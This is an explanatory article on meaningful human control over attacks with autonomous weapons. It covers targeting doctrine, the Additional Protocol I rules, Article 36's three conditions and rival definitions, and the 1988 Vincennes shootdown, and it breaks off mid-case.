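# Meaningful human control over individual attacks: what operators must know, do and answer for

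## What an attack is and what the law already asks of those who order it

Meaningful human control is the demand that people be involved enough in every attack with a weapon for someone to judge it beforehand and answer for it afterwards. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons and is named after a treaty article on checking whether new weapons would be lawful. In 2013 it proposed three conditions for each attack: information, a positive human action and accountability. It was responding to the prospect of autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The proposal draws on armed forces' routines for preparing attacks and lawyers' rules for judging them, both of which existed long before diplomats began discussing such weapons.

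### From a suspicion to a strike

Suppose an army believes that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. The US armed forces would go from that belief to a strike by following the six-phase cycle in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

In the first phase of the cycle, the commander of the joint force, who directs units from several services, sets objectives and priorities, fixes the criteria for identifying targets and decides who else may approve targets. In the second phase, intelligence analysts work out what the warehouse does for the enemy and what the enemy would lose without it. They collect the evidence in a folder, which other intelligence agencies vet. Staff then validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). They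 also consult the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

Planners then match weapons to targets. They work out which bomb, and how many, would wreck the warehouse, while trained staff estimate the harm to people and buildings around it. If the expected harm passes a threshold for that theatre of war, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Under the doctrine, the decision cannot rest on casualty estimates alone. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and an order goes out to a unit. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and the staff on all of this, but the commander makes the decision.

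The unit plans its mission and carries it out in six shorter steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For a target planned in advance, these steps mostly confirm what others have already decided. The unit checks whether it has the right building, whether the building still matters, and whether anything around it has changed. Then the operator, perhaps a pilot or a drone crew, releases the weapon. Analysts study the damage in the last phase, and if the bomb plainly missed, a commander may order another.

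Each person in this chain knows something different. The analyst knows why the warehouse is in the folder, the commander has seen a summary, and the operator has the most recent view of the street but has usually taken the reasons on trust. Quite possibly, none of them has ever been near the warehouse. Quéguiner, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that those who decide on attacks nearly always rely on indirect information, and writes that each link in the chain carries its own responsibility. An intelligence service answers for unreliable information, and a commander who had good information answers for a wrong decision caused by incompetence, negligence or bad faith.

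Much of the cycle is shortened when a target appears unexpectedly. American doctrine handles such targets separately, through dynamic targeting, which usually covers decisions within the current 24 hours. A single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may go from finding a target to engaging it after a much shorter approval process. This can make the checks less reliable. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch assessment of the 2003 war in Iraq, which found that American estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets, but that there was no time to make them precise enough for emerging ones, and disproportionate bombing was often the result.

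In military usage, a "target" is something that staff are considering for action, even if no one has yet judged whether attacking it would be lawful. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, states in a footnote that a legal assessment must come before any engagement, whatever list the object is on.

### How much one attack can hold

The law's main duties apply to attacks. Article 49 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which added detailed rules on combat to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so returning fire is also an attack. Drawing up a list of targets or moving troops is not in itself an attack, although a looser duty of constant care for civilians covers military operations in general. In the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, Heyns, Casey-Maslen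 and Probert argue for a wider meaning for particular objects, under which looting a hospital or carrying off cultural treasures would count as attacking them, but they leave the meaning for combat unchanged.

Article 49 does not limit how many shots one attack may include, how long it may last or how much ground it may cover. The lack of limits has practical uses, which some states have acted to preserve. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole", as the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* records. Australia made a similar declaration, which the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces.

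Quéguiner illustrates the reason with an army that wants to stop an enemy advance by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge gains almost nothing if the others stand, so a pilot who weighs only that gain against the harm to civilians living beside the bridge might call the raid disproportionate. But the raids may be proportionate when weighed together. On this view, one attack can include many strikes by different crews on different objects.

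The Protocol sets one explicit limit on how broadly an attack can be defined. Bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective is indiscriminate, and so unlawful. A commander therefore may not draw a line around a whole district and call it the target. The rule does not limit how long an attack may go on, or how many objects outside populated areas one decision may cover.

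This gap worries Article 36. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks, its managing partner Richard Moyes accepted that an attack may involve several applications of force against several objects, but argued that it needs some boundary in space, time or concept if the law is to work. Otherwise a general could judge a whole campaign acceptable on balance, and so approve individual strikes that would each have been illegal. Moyes feared that autonomous weapons would encourage this, because when a machine can keep finding targets for hours, it is convenient to treat those hours as one attack. Such a drift in legal practice is hard to prove or disprove in advance, but nothing in Article 49 would prevent it.

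### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules govern what a commander may do to the warehouse. The first, distinction, requires forces to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of rockets qualifies. It probably no longer does if the enemy moved the rockets out last week and has no further plans for the building, which is why relying on old information is dangerous. If there is doubt about whether a place that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is being used for military purposes, the attacker must presume that it is not. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. When the United Kingdom ratified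 Additional Protocol I, it narrowed the presumption about persons to cases where substantial doubt remains after the information has been assessed. Distinction also protects fighters who are surrendering or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, a reckless strike may break this rule even if it kills nobody, and one that kills far more people than anyone could have foreseen may still satisfy it. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so somebody has to make that judgement in each case.

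The third rule, on precautions, comes closest to describing what people must do. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low, and drop any plan whose expected harm would be excessive. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn the population when circumstances permit.

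Quéguiner reads "feasible" to mean that a state need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment but must make systematic use of the best means reasonably available to it, and that a commander in doubt must seek more information before launching an attack. Bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Choosing tactics can be as simple as choosing the hour or the direction of approach. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack city bridges along their length, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river and miss the houses. Quéguiner also holds that a force with precision weapons must use them where practicable, but concedes that most legal writers disagree.

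Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it turns out that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, but the article does not say who must call it off. Quéguiner reads this duty as binding everyone involved, down to the crew. In the example of the bridges, a tank driver who sees a crowd of refugees sheltering under the bridge cannot fire on the assumption that the planners have allowed for them, and must at least pause and ask for confirmation.

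Two incidents from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia illustrate this duty. On 14 April, after several attacks on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military, since Yugoslav forces rarely moved in columns that long. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. The check came too late for the people hit by the first bombs, and Quéguiner notes that the planners might still be liable for not having doubted sooner. In the other incident, disclosed at a NATO briefing on 18 April, a pilot had already fired at a radar when a church came into view beside it. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded in the woods. This was possible only because the pilot could still control the weapon after launch.

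Who must take precautions is less settled than the text suggests. Some states have declared that certain precautions concern only commanders above a given level. A contribution to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's Sanremo Roundtable (2021) rejects that limit and argues that the duty falls on anyone with both the authority and the practical ability to act on it. Under this test, an operator who can see the street and abort the attack has the duty, while one who sees only coordinates has little information to act on, whatever their authority.

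The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided, not on what came to light later. Australia spelled out this standard when it declared that those responsible for attacks necessarily decide on their assessment of information from all sources available to them at the time. The standard is fair to individuals, but when an attack depends on a long chain of people, civilians can be killed without anyone having clearly broken a rule. For example, an analyst may have made an understandable mistake, the commander may have relied on a folder that looked sound, and the operator may have had no reason to question the order.

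The treaty had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and Türkiye have not signed. So the Protocol as a treaty bound neither Israel in Gaza nor the United States in its 2026 war with Iran. This matters less in practice because the main rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed and covers civil wars too, as the ICRC explains in its online casebook. The American targeting manual restates distinction and proportionality in nearly the treaty's words. It differs from many other readings in counting objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, even if their contribution to the fighting is remote.

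### What the person chooses and what the machine chooses

These rules assume that somebody has a particular object in mind, which is truer of some weapons than others. With a remotely operated weapon, a person watches through a camera and steers or aims until the end. People largely piloted the earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries its own warhead, and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

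The Switchblade could also keep pursuing a chosen target if the data link failed. A weapon in that mode follows the target on its own, but a human chose that particular vehicle, on that particular road, shortly before. US rules class a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar transmitters without anyone having to pick out the particular radar beforehand. A human chooses the class of targets, and which member of the class gets hit depends on what is transmitting at the time. Such a weapon has a target profile instead of a specific object to hit. The profile is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as marking a target. Users of autonomous weapons therefore likely will not know who or what they will strike, or when and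 where, according to the ICRC's June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*.

A profile is also different from a military objective. An armoured vehicle may give off much the same heat whether its crew is fighting or trying to surrender, yet the law forbids attacking the crew in the second case. Someone who selects a specific target can check whether it is lawful to attack at that moment, but someone who selects a class has to predict that whatever matches the profile, in that area and over that period, will be lawful to attack. That prediction may be reliable at sea with few civilians about, but in a town it becomes less reliable as the area and period grow.

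The border between the two can shift during a mission. Just Security describes a swarm of drones launched at a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The existing American wording does not settle whether drones that then hunt for single tanks nearby are still attacking the group the commander approved, or simply any tank they can find.

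Lawyers disagree about whether present law allows a machine to make such selections at all. Article 36 argues that only humans can be "those who plan or decide", so a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, likewise concludes that people must keep active control over each attack and confine it in space and time, while acknowledging that no rule specifically prohibits or restricts autonomy in weapons. The opposing view is that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. The treaty's wording favours Article 36's reading, since its drafters were plainly writing for people. But that reading would restrict machines less than it seems to, because if everything a swarm does in an afternoon counts as one attack, a single human judgement beforehand is enough.

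Decision-support software proposes, ranks or describes targets, and people decide what to do with the output. It therefore belongs in the early phases of the cycle, with the work of the analyst and the planner. Definitions built around weapons tend to leave it out because it doesn't fire anything, even though it can shape what everyone later in the cycle believes about the warehouse.

Two common labels describe the human's role. A person "in the loop" must approve each engagement before it happens. A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that will engage unless someone intervenes. Both labels can apply to the operator of the same machine. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop.

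The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" indicate whether a person must approve an attack or can stop it, but not what that person has seen, how long they had, or whether they could tell a wrong target from a right one. The advocacy group Article 36 argued in 2016 that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. A supervisor on the loop, watching a clear picture of an empty stretch of sea, may understand far more about the next engagement than an operator in the loop who approves a set of coordinates every few seconds.

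## The 2013 proposal: information, positive action and accountability

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36 welcomed the promise in its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013), but doubted that it ruled out much. Two years earlier the Ministry of Defence had considered an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports its finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. It thought the necessary artificial intelligence might be less than 15 years away.

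Someone would still have set that aircraft's search area and target type, so a minister could truthfully have said it was under human control. Article 36 needed a term for the control that would be missing, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

### The three conditions

The paper lists three requirements and leaves room for more. The first is that the operator, and others responsible for planning, need "adequate contextual information on the target area", which means knowing who and what is there. They also need to know "why any specific object has been suggested as a target for attack", what the mission's objectives are, and what immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have in that place. The second is that "initiating the attack should require a positive action by a human operator". The third is that those who assess the information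 and execute the attack must be "accountable for the outcomes of the attack".

Article 36 hardly comments on the separate items, but each matches a judgement that the law already demands. In the rocket warehouse example, nobody can estimate the harm to civilians without information on the area. A planner who knows the coordinates and the thickness of the roof, but not that a family has moved in next door, doesn't have enough information to make that estimate. Neither does a planner whose information about the street is a month old.

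Someone who knows the reasons for choosing an object can challenge the choice. An officer can check a report that a drone filmed men unloading rockets at the site on Tuesday, but can check a score of 87 out of 100 only if they can find out what went into it. The wording doesn't specify who or what suggested the target, so it covers both an analyst's folder and a computer's list.

Mission objectives matter because proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A crew told only to destroy a warehouse can't tell whether doing so still offers any military advantage after the enemy has left town. Information about longer-term effects is probably the hardest to supply. If the bomb also breaks a water main, the harm may continue for months after the deaths from the strike have been counted.

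A positive action is a deliberate human act without which the attack does not start. A weapon that fires at the end of a countdown unless its supervisor objects would fail this condition, however alert and well informed the supervisor is. It would also fire if the supervisor were distracted or the connection dropped.

The condition on accountability is the least developed of the three. Article 36 does not say to whom people must answer, or whether it means criminal trial, military discipline or compensation. Accountability for "outcomes" also goes further than the law, which does not judge commanders by hindsight. Taken literally, it would make an officer answer for a death that nobody could have foreseen. It seems more plausible to read the condition as requiring somebody to explain the death and put right what went wrong. On either reading, an attack fails the condition if the analyst,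 the commander and the operator can each correctly say that the mistake lay elsewhere, or if all of them can blame the software (the "responsibility gap" that critics of autonomous weapons fear).

In November 2013 Article 36 took the idea to diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. Its memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), describes an earlier version of the "fire" button example, in which a person presses the button whenever a light comes on. That person always meets the condition on action but never meets the condition on information.

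In the memorandum, Article 36 also tests the idea on a weapon that armies already owned, the sensor-fused shell. A commander chooses an area and fires the shell over it. The shell's sensors look for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. But a tractor, a lorry or a school bus has a warm engine too. Article 36 did not conclude that such shells are always beyond control. If the area is small and fixed and the time short, a commander can be expected to know what else there might match, and can decide accordingly.

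This fits the 2013 list a little awkwardly, because nobody has suggested a "specific object" as a target before the shell is fired. The commander can only know what kind of object will trigger the shell and what objects of that kind are in the area. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) built on this point by proposing rules on what target profiles may contain.

### Why the conditions apply to each attack

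Moyes's worry about ever larger attacks goes back to the April paper. Article 36 wrote there that control is no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the expected effects.

Suppose a commander studies one square kilometre and approves a drone that will spend ten minutes there striking whatever fits its target profile. The next day the same commander, with the same staff, approves a drone for 200 square kilometres and eight hours. Each approval involves one human judgement, one positive action and one accountable officer. But the second judgement has to cover perhaps dozens of strikes, some on vehicles that arrive after the approval, near people nobody has counted, so the commander makes it knowing very little about any individual strike.

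In a 2016 paper for Article 36, Moyes gives a rough rule for this dilution: where surroundings are equally complex, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's intentions may change after launch.

In a companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes also argued that control must exist at the tactical level, the lowest level of command at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. An order from a distant headquarters to destroy the enemy's armour would not count as control over the attacks that follow.

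Many states answer that they already review the legality of every new weapon. Article 36 considers this circular because, if autonomous weapons gradually broaden the meaning of "attack", reviewers will be testing them against a standard that their use has already loosened.

The proposal's weak point is still that the law does not define where one attack ends, which Roff and Moyes concede. The condition on information limits the size of an attack better than the word "attack" does, because an attack is too large once nobody can have adequate information about all of it.

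### What the 2016 papers added

The 2013 list covers what people know about the target and the effects, but includes little about the machine. An officer might know every house in a street and still not know that the weapon can mistake a tractor for a tank. The 2016 papers therefore begin with the technology, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. This means it should respond in expected ways, fail rarely and harmlessly, and work in a way that its actual users can understand. Roff and Moyes add that users should be able to question a system about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions. They also warn that predictability depends on where a weapon is used as well as on the machine itself, so a weapon that behaves predictably in a desert may not do so in a market.

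The other addition is that a person must start the weapon while the facts behind the decision still hold, since information goes out of date. If the weapon will operate for long, there may also need to be a way to stop it. The addition closes a loophole in the original list, which might have allowed one well-informed activation in the morning to authorise whatever the weapon did that evening.

However, Roff and Moyes interpret the new requirement broadly. "Timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". A software cut-out that halts a drone at the edge of its zone would apparently qualify. This is sensible engineering for weapons that work faster than people can react, but it means that part of what they call human control can be automatic.

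They also argue that accountability should extend beyond the commander who uses a weapon to the organisations that design, buy and maintain it. It should also influence conduct in advance, since people who expect consequences have a reason to take care.

### Rival lists

Other groups soon wrote their own definitions. The strictest came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of scholars who campaign on military robots, unrelated to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In a statement to the first CCW meeting on the subject, ICRAC (2014) called for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", active thought about the target with enough time to deliberate, and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. ICRAC's 2018 *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* again call for "full" awareness and specify that a commander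 needs it when starting a specific attack.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) that this standard has hardly ever been met in war. They wrote that people have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. In their view, a definition that rules out even the sling cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

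They began instead with how forces fight now. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft that is visible only on a screen, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without anyone pressing a button for each target. They judged that people exercise meaningful control of some kind in all these cases, and they drew three components from them: operators make informed, conscious decisions; operators have enough information to ensure that their own action is lawful; and the weapon is designed and tested, and its operators properly trained, so that they can control it.

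Their criticism of "full" awareness is persuasive, and they prefer Article 36's "adequate". But because they draw their definition from present practice, nearly all of present practice will meet it, including any parts that ought to trouble us. They are less dismissive of the concept than they may sound, since they present their list as a contribution to a continuing discussion. In a statement to the CCW the following month, CNAS (2015) took no position on whether states should adopt the concept.

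The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, concluded in their 2019 working paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, that no single standard could suit every weapon. They argued that human control should prevent malfunctions from killing civilians, keep someone legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. How much control this requires depends on what the weapon is doing, where, and how it works.

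*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* adapts a five-step scale developed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which also appears in Sharkey (2018). At level 1 a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 a program offers alternatives and a human chooses. At level 3 the program selects and a human must approve. At level 4 the program selects and attacks unless a human stops it, and at level 5 it selects and attacks with no further human involvement.

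Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the rule for all weapons and let states agree on exceptions by treaty. Level 3 might be acceptable for a fixed target that people chose during planning, or in a desert or on the high seas where no civilians are present. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defensive systems such as the American Phalanx, which shoots at missiles approaching a ship. Any feature that makes a weapon harder to predict, such as swarming, loitering in search of targets or learning from data, would push it back towards levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the targets.

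The British Brimstone missile is their borderline case. In one mode it searches a "kill box" drawn by the operator and strikes what it finds there. The operator must believe the box contains valid targets, or the missile is wasted, but the missile selects among them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow this as an exception. They point out that an earlier, autonomous-only version did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a human select the target by laser. That is good evidence that even a military user saw a problem, but it comes from one campaign fought among civilians, and the same air force might have judged the missile differently against a column of tanks in open country.

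| Proposal | What people must know | What people must do | Stopping the attack | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information on the area, the reasons for the target, the objectives and the effects | Take a positive action to start each attack | Not mentioned | Those who assess the information and execute the attack answer for outcomes |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything about the target area, including changes since planning | Think actively about the target, with time to deliberate | Must be possible, and fast | Not listed |
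| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to ensure that their own action is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | Not required after launch | Expected to follow from the other conditions |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the setting | Start the weapon while that information still holds | Possible in time, by a human or another system | Extends to designers and organisations |
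| Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019 | Enough to understand the machine's data and reasons | Choose the target, or only approve or supervise in agreed exceptions | A human veto for defensive systems | Someone must remain criminally answerable |

The positions differ most in practice on defensive systems. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a human veto for these systems, and ICRAC, though otherwise strict, said they might be acceptable against military objects. Under Article 36's wording, their acceptability depends on whether switching the system on counts as the positive action that starts an attack, or whether each incoming missile requires a separate action.

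The idea that control should vary with the setting has lasted. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, each with a limit on autonomy for a set period. A drone might attack freely in an empty cell but need a higher certification or direct human control when it enters a cell with a hospital.

### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Diplomats quickly took to the phrase "meaningful human control". Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, had called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in a 2013 report. The Arms Control Association reported that he saw "a lot of interest" in the phrase at the first CCW meeting on these weapons in May 2014. An American official replied that it was premature to say where the talks might lead. Horowitz and Scharre feared that, without a definition, the phrase would become a pleasant-sounding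 slogan that seemed to settle the matter while letting everyone mean something different by it.

Article 36 has never denied that "meaningful" is open to interpretation. Moyes replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would raise the same question, and that "meaningful" merely marks where states must write down what they require. This is a fair answer to governments that object to the adjective but propose another, as the United States does with "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is a less convincing defence of the lists, because they explain "meaningful" with words that are also open to interpretation, such as "adequate", "timely" and "to a certain standard".

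The law of war has always relied on similarly imprecise terms. Commanders judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive" and whether a precaution is "feasible", though nobody can define either threshold exactly. They can do this because manuals, trials and decades of argument have partly clarified what those words mean. "Adequate information" has so far had very little such clarification.

### The pilot in the rain

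A more damaging objection is that many ordinary attacks might fail the test. Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 people with targeting experience, describes one in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 is to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Before take-off the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended bombs and an estimate of the harm to civilians. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already vetted the target. Someone loads the coordinates into the aircraft, and the pilot flies to the zone from which the bombs can reach the compound. Clouds hide the ground, so the pilot will typically see neither the compound nor anyone near it. The aircraft's computer indicates the best moment for release, and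 the pilot presses the switch. The bombs steer themselves by satellite. Because the estimated harm to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for final permission. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

The pilot takes a positive action and knows more than the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. But all of that knowledge is second-hand, and the pilot can't check it against the scene below. Ekelhof notes that when a target appears during a flight, the pilot may receive too little information to know even what type of target it is. Because control is spread over many people, Ekelhof concludes that asking whether the operator has meaningful control may be the wrong question, and that one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, therefore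 puts targeting practice at the core of any analysis of meaningful human control.

This is hard to dispute as a description of air forces, but it is a weaker objection to the 2013 proposal than it first appears. Article 36 asked that "a human operator, and others responsible for attack planning" have the information, which already seems to include people outside the cockpit. Horowitz and Scharre also accept that no one person needs the complete picture, provided that people do not trust others blindly and that each person answers for their own part.

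The disagreement is over whether the information behind an attack must ever be brought together. Article 36 accepts that many people and systems may supply the facts, but says that understanding of the aim, the weapon and the setting has to "coalesce" somewhere, so that someone can make an informed judgement. Ekelhof points out that higher-level staff who develop and approve targets have often not yet considered which weapon to use. In such a case, the approving officer knows the reasons for the target, the planner knows the bomb and the pilot knows the weather, and it is possible that nobody ever puts the three together.

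That looks more like a fault in the organisation than a reason to relax the test. If control "by the organisation" were enough, a force could hand one position after another to software and still claim each time that the whole remained under control. Amoroso and Tamburrini see this danger in the Dutch government's approach, which locates human control at the planning stage. They write that this approach may work for fixed targets known in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for new targets where civilians live. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, similarly treats spreading decisions across people and networked systems as a basic ethical and legal problem.

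### Could more control mean more dead civilians?

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua (2020) disputes that more human control is always better. A weapon that learns from data might one day identify targets more accurately than people do. Requiring a human to approve each attack, or to be able to override the weapon at any time, could then make compliance with the law worse. Hua thinks it far from clear that the law demands any minimum of human control over such weapons, and proposes a test of whether one can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply. Hua would also require designers to program the weapon to keep civilian harm as low as possible, where they can.

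Hua also says that such weapons would be hard to predict and understand. This doesn't quite defeat the argument, because testing can show that a system makes fewer mistakes than people without showing where it will make the next one. But the tests would have to resemble the war, and an enemy will try to make the war differ from the tests.

Amoroso and Tamburrini add that machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers had repeatedly fooled learning systems into bizarre errors that a human would notice at once, so a person checking the machine could prevent some disasters even if the machine were better on average. This supports keeping a human check for as long as that difference lasts. It does not answer Hua's argument about a future in which human overrides cause more deaths than they prevent. Whether they would is an empirical question, and Hua relies on what such weapons might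 be able to do, without measurements from combat.

Article 36 anticipated part of this argument in 2013, when it criticised the Ministry of Defence for treating proportionality as a problem that a machine might find "difficult to solve". It replied that proportionality requires somebody to make a moral judgement and has no solution to compute. It also argued that the law keeps its force because people who could break it repeatedly choose to comply. On this view, a machine that could not choose to break the law would add nothing to that practice, and nobody would want to deploy one that could. The point about proportionality is strong. The second argument concerns whether the law keeps its force over generations, and a family living beside the warehouse might reasonably care more about which method is less likely to kill them.

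### Dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons therefore object to them even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, as Shany and Shereshevsky do in *Programmed to Obey* (2025). The best-known argument of this kind appeals to human dignity. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) holds that humans should have the power to decide on the use of force because they have reason and can apply principles and past experience to a particular case. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue from the victim's side that a person facing an autonomous weapon cannot even hope to appeal to a shared humanity, as they could with a human attacker. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when such a weapon attacks, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is itself disrespectful.

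Many people share the intuition. Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with opposition highest among active-duty troops. Article 36 cited the survey in its memorandum.

The philosopher Susanne Burri is unpersuaded, arguing that a robot that attacks a combatant as its program directs is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. One can reply that people launch the weapon, whereas nobody sends the lion. Those people can show respect or fail to, and they may fail by arranging matters so that no one ever has to consider the person who will die. Such consideration also matters in practice. The law allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters but rarely obliges them to, and a soldier who sees a frightened teenager with a rifle may hold fire. A weapon that attacks whatever fits its profile will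 not hold fire unless somebody thought of that case beforehand.

Ekelhof's pilot is still a problem for the argument. The people in the compound cannot appeal to anyone either, and the person who releases the bombs never sees them. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim as an individual, then much of the bombing that states now regard as lawful violates it, as artillery fire did long before computers. If dignity requires only that a human decided at some point that the people in a certain place may be killed, then a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small area known to hold only enemy soldiers also meets the requirement.

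## Air-defence errors: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missiles in 2003

The captain of a warship may have a few minutes to judge whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack, usually without seeing it. Armed forces handed much of that work to computers decades ago, so air defence offers some of the oldest combat evidence on Article 36's three conditions. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes deliberately fired on what he took for a fighter and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet, and it is less clear that anyone made a comparable decision.

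### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Fighters and airliners shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. American commanders had warned the ship to expect trouble around the 4 July weekend.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, tracked the airliner correctly throughout. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony and reconstructed the episode minute by minute.

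| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it unknown and assumed hostile |
| 10:20 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet, still sending only 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand in acknowledgement |
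| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | The captain hears that the aircraft is descending, and decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | The captain turns the firing key and two missiles launch |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship and killed all 290 people on board.

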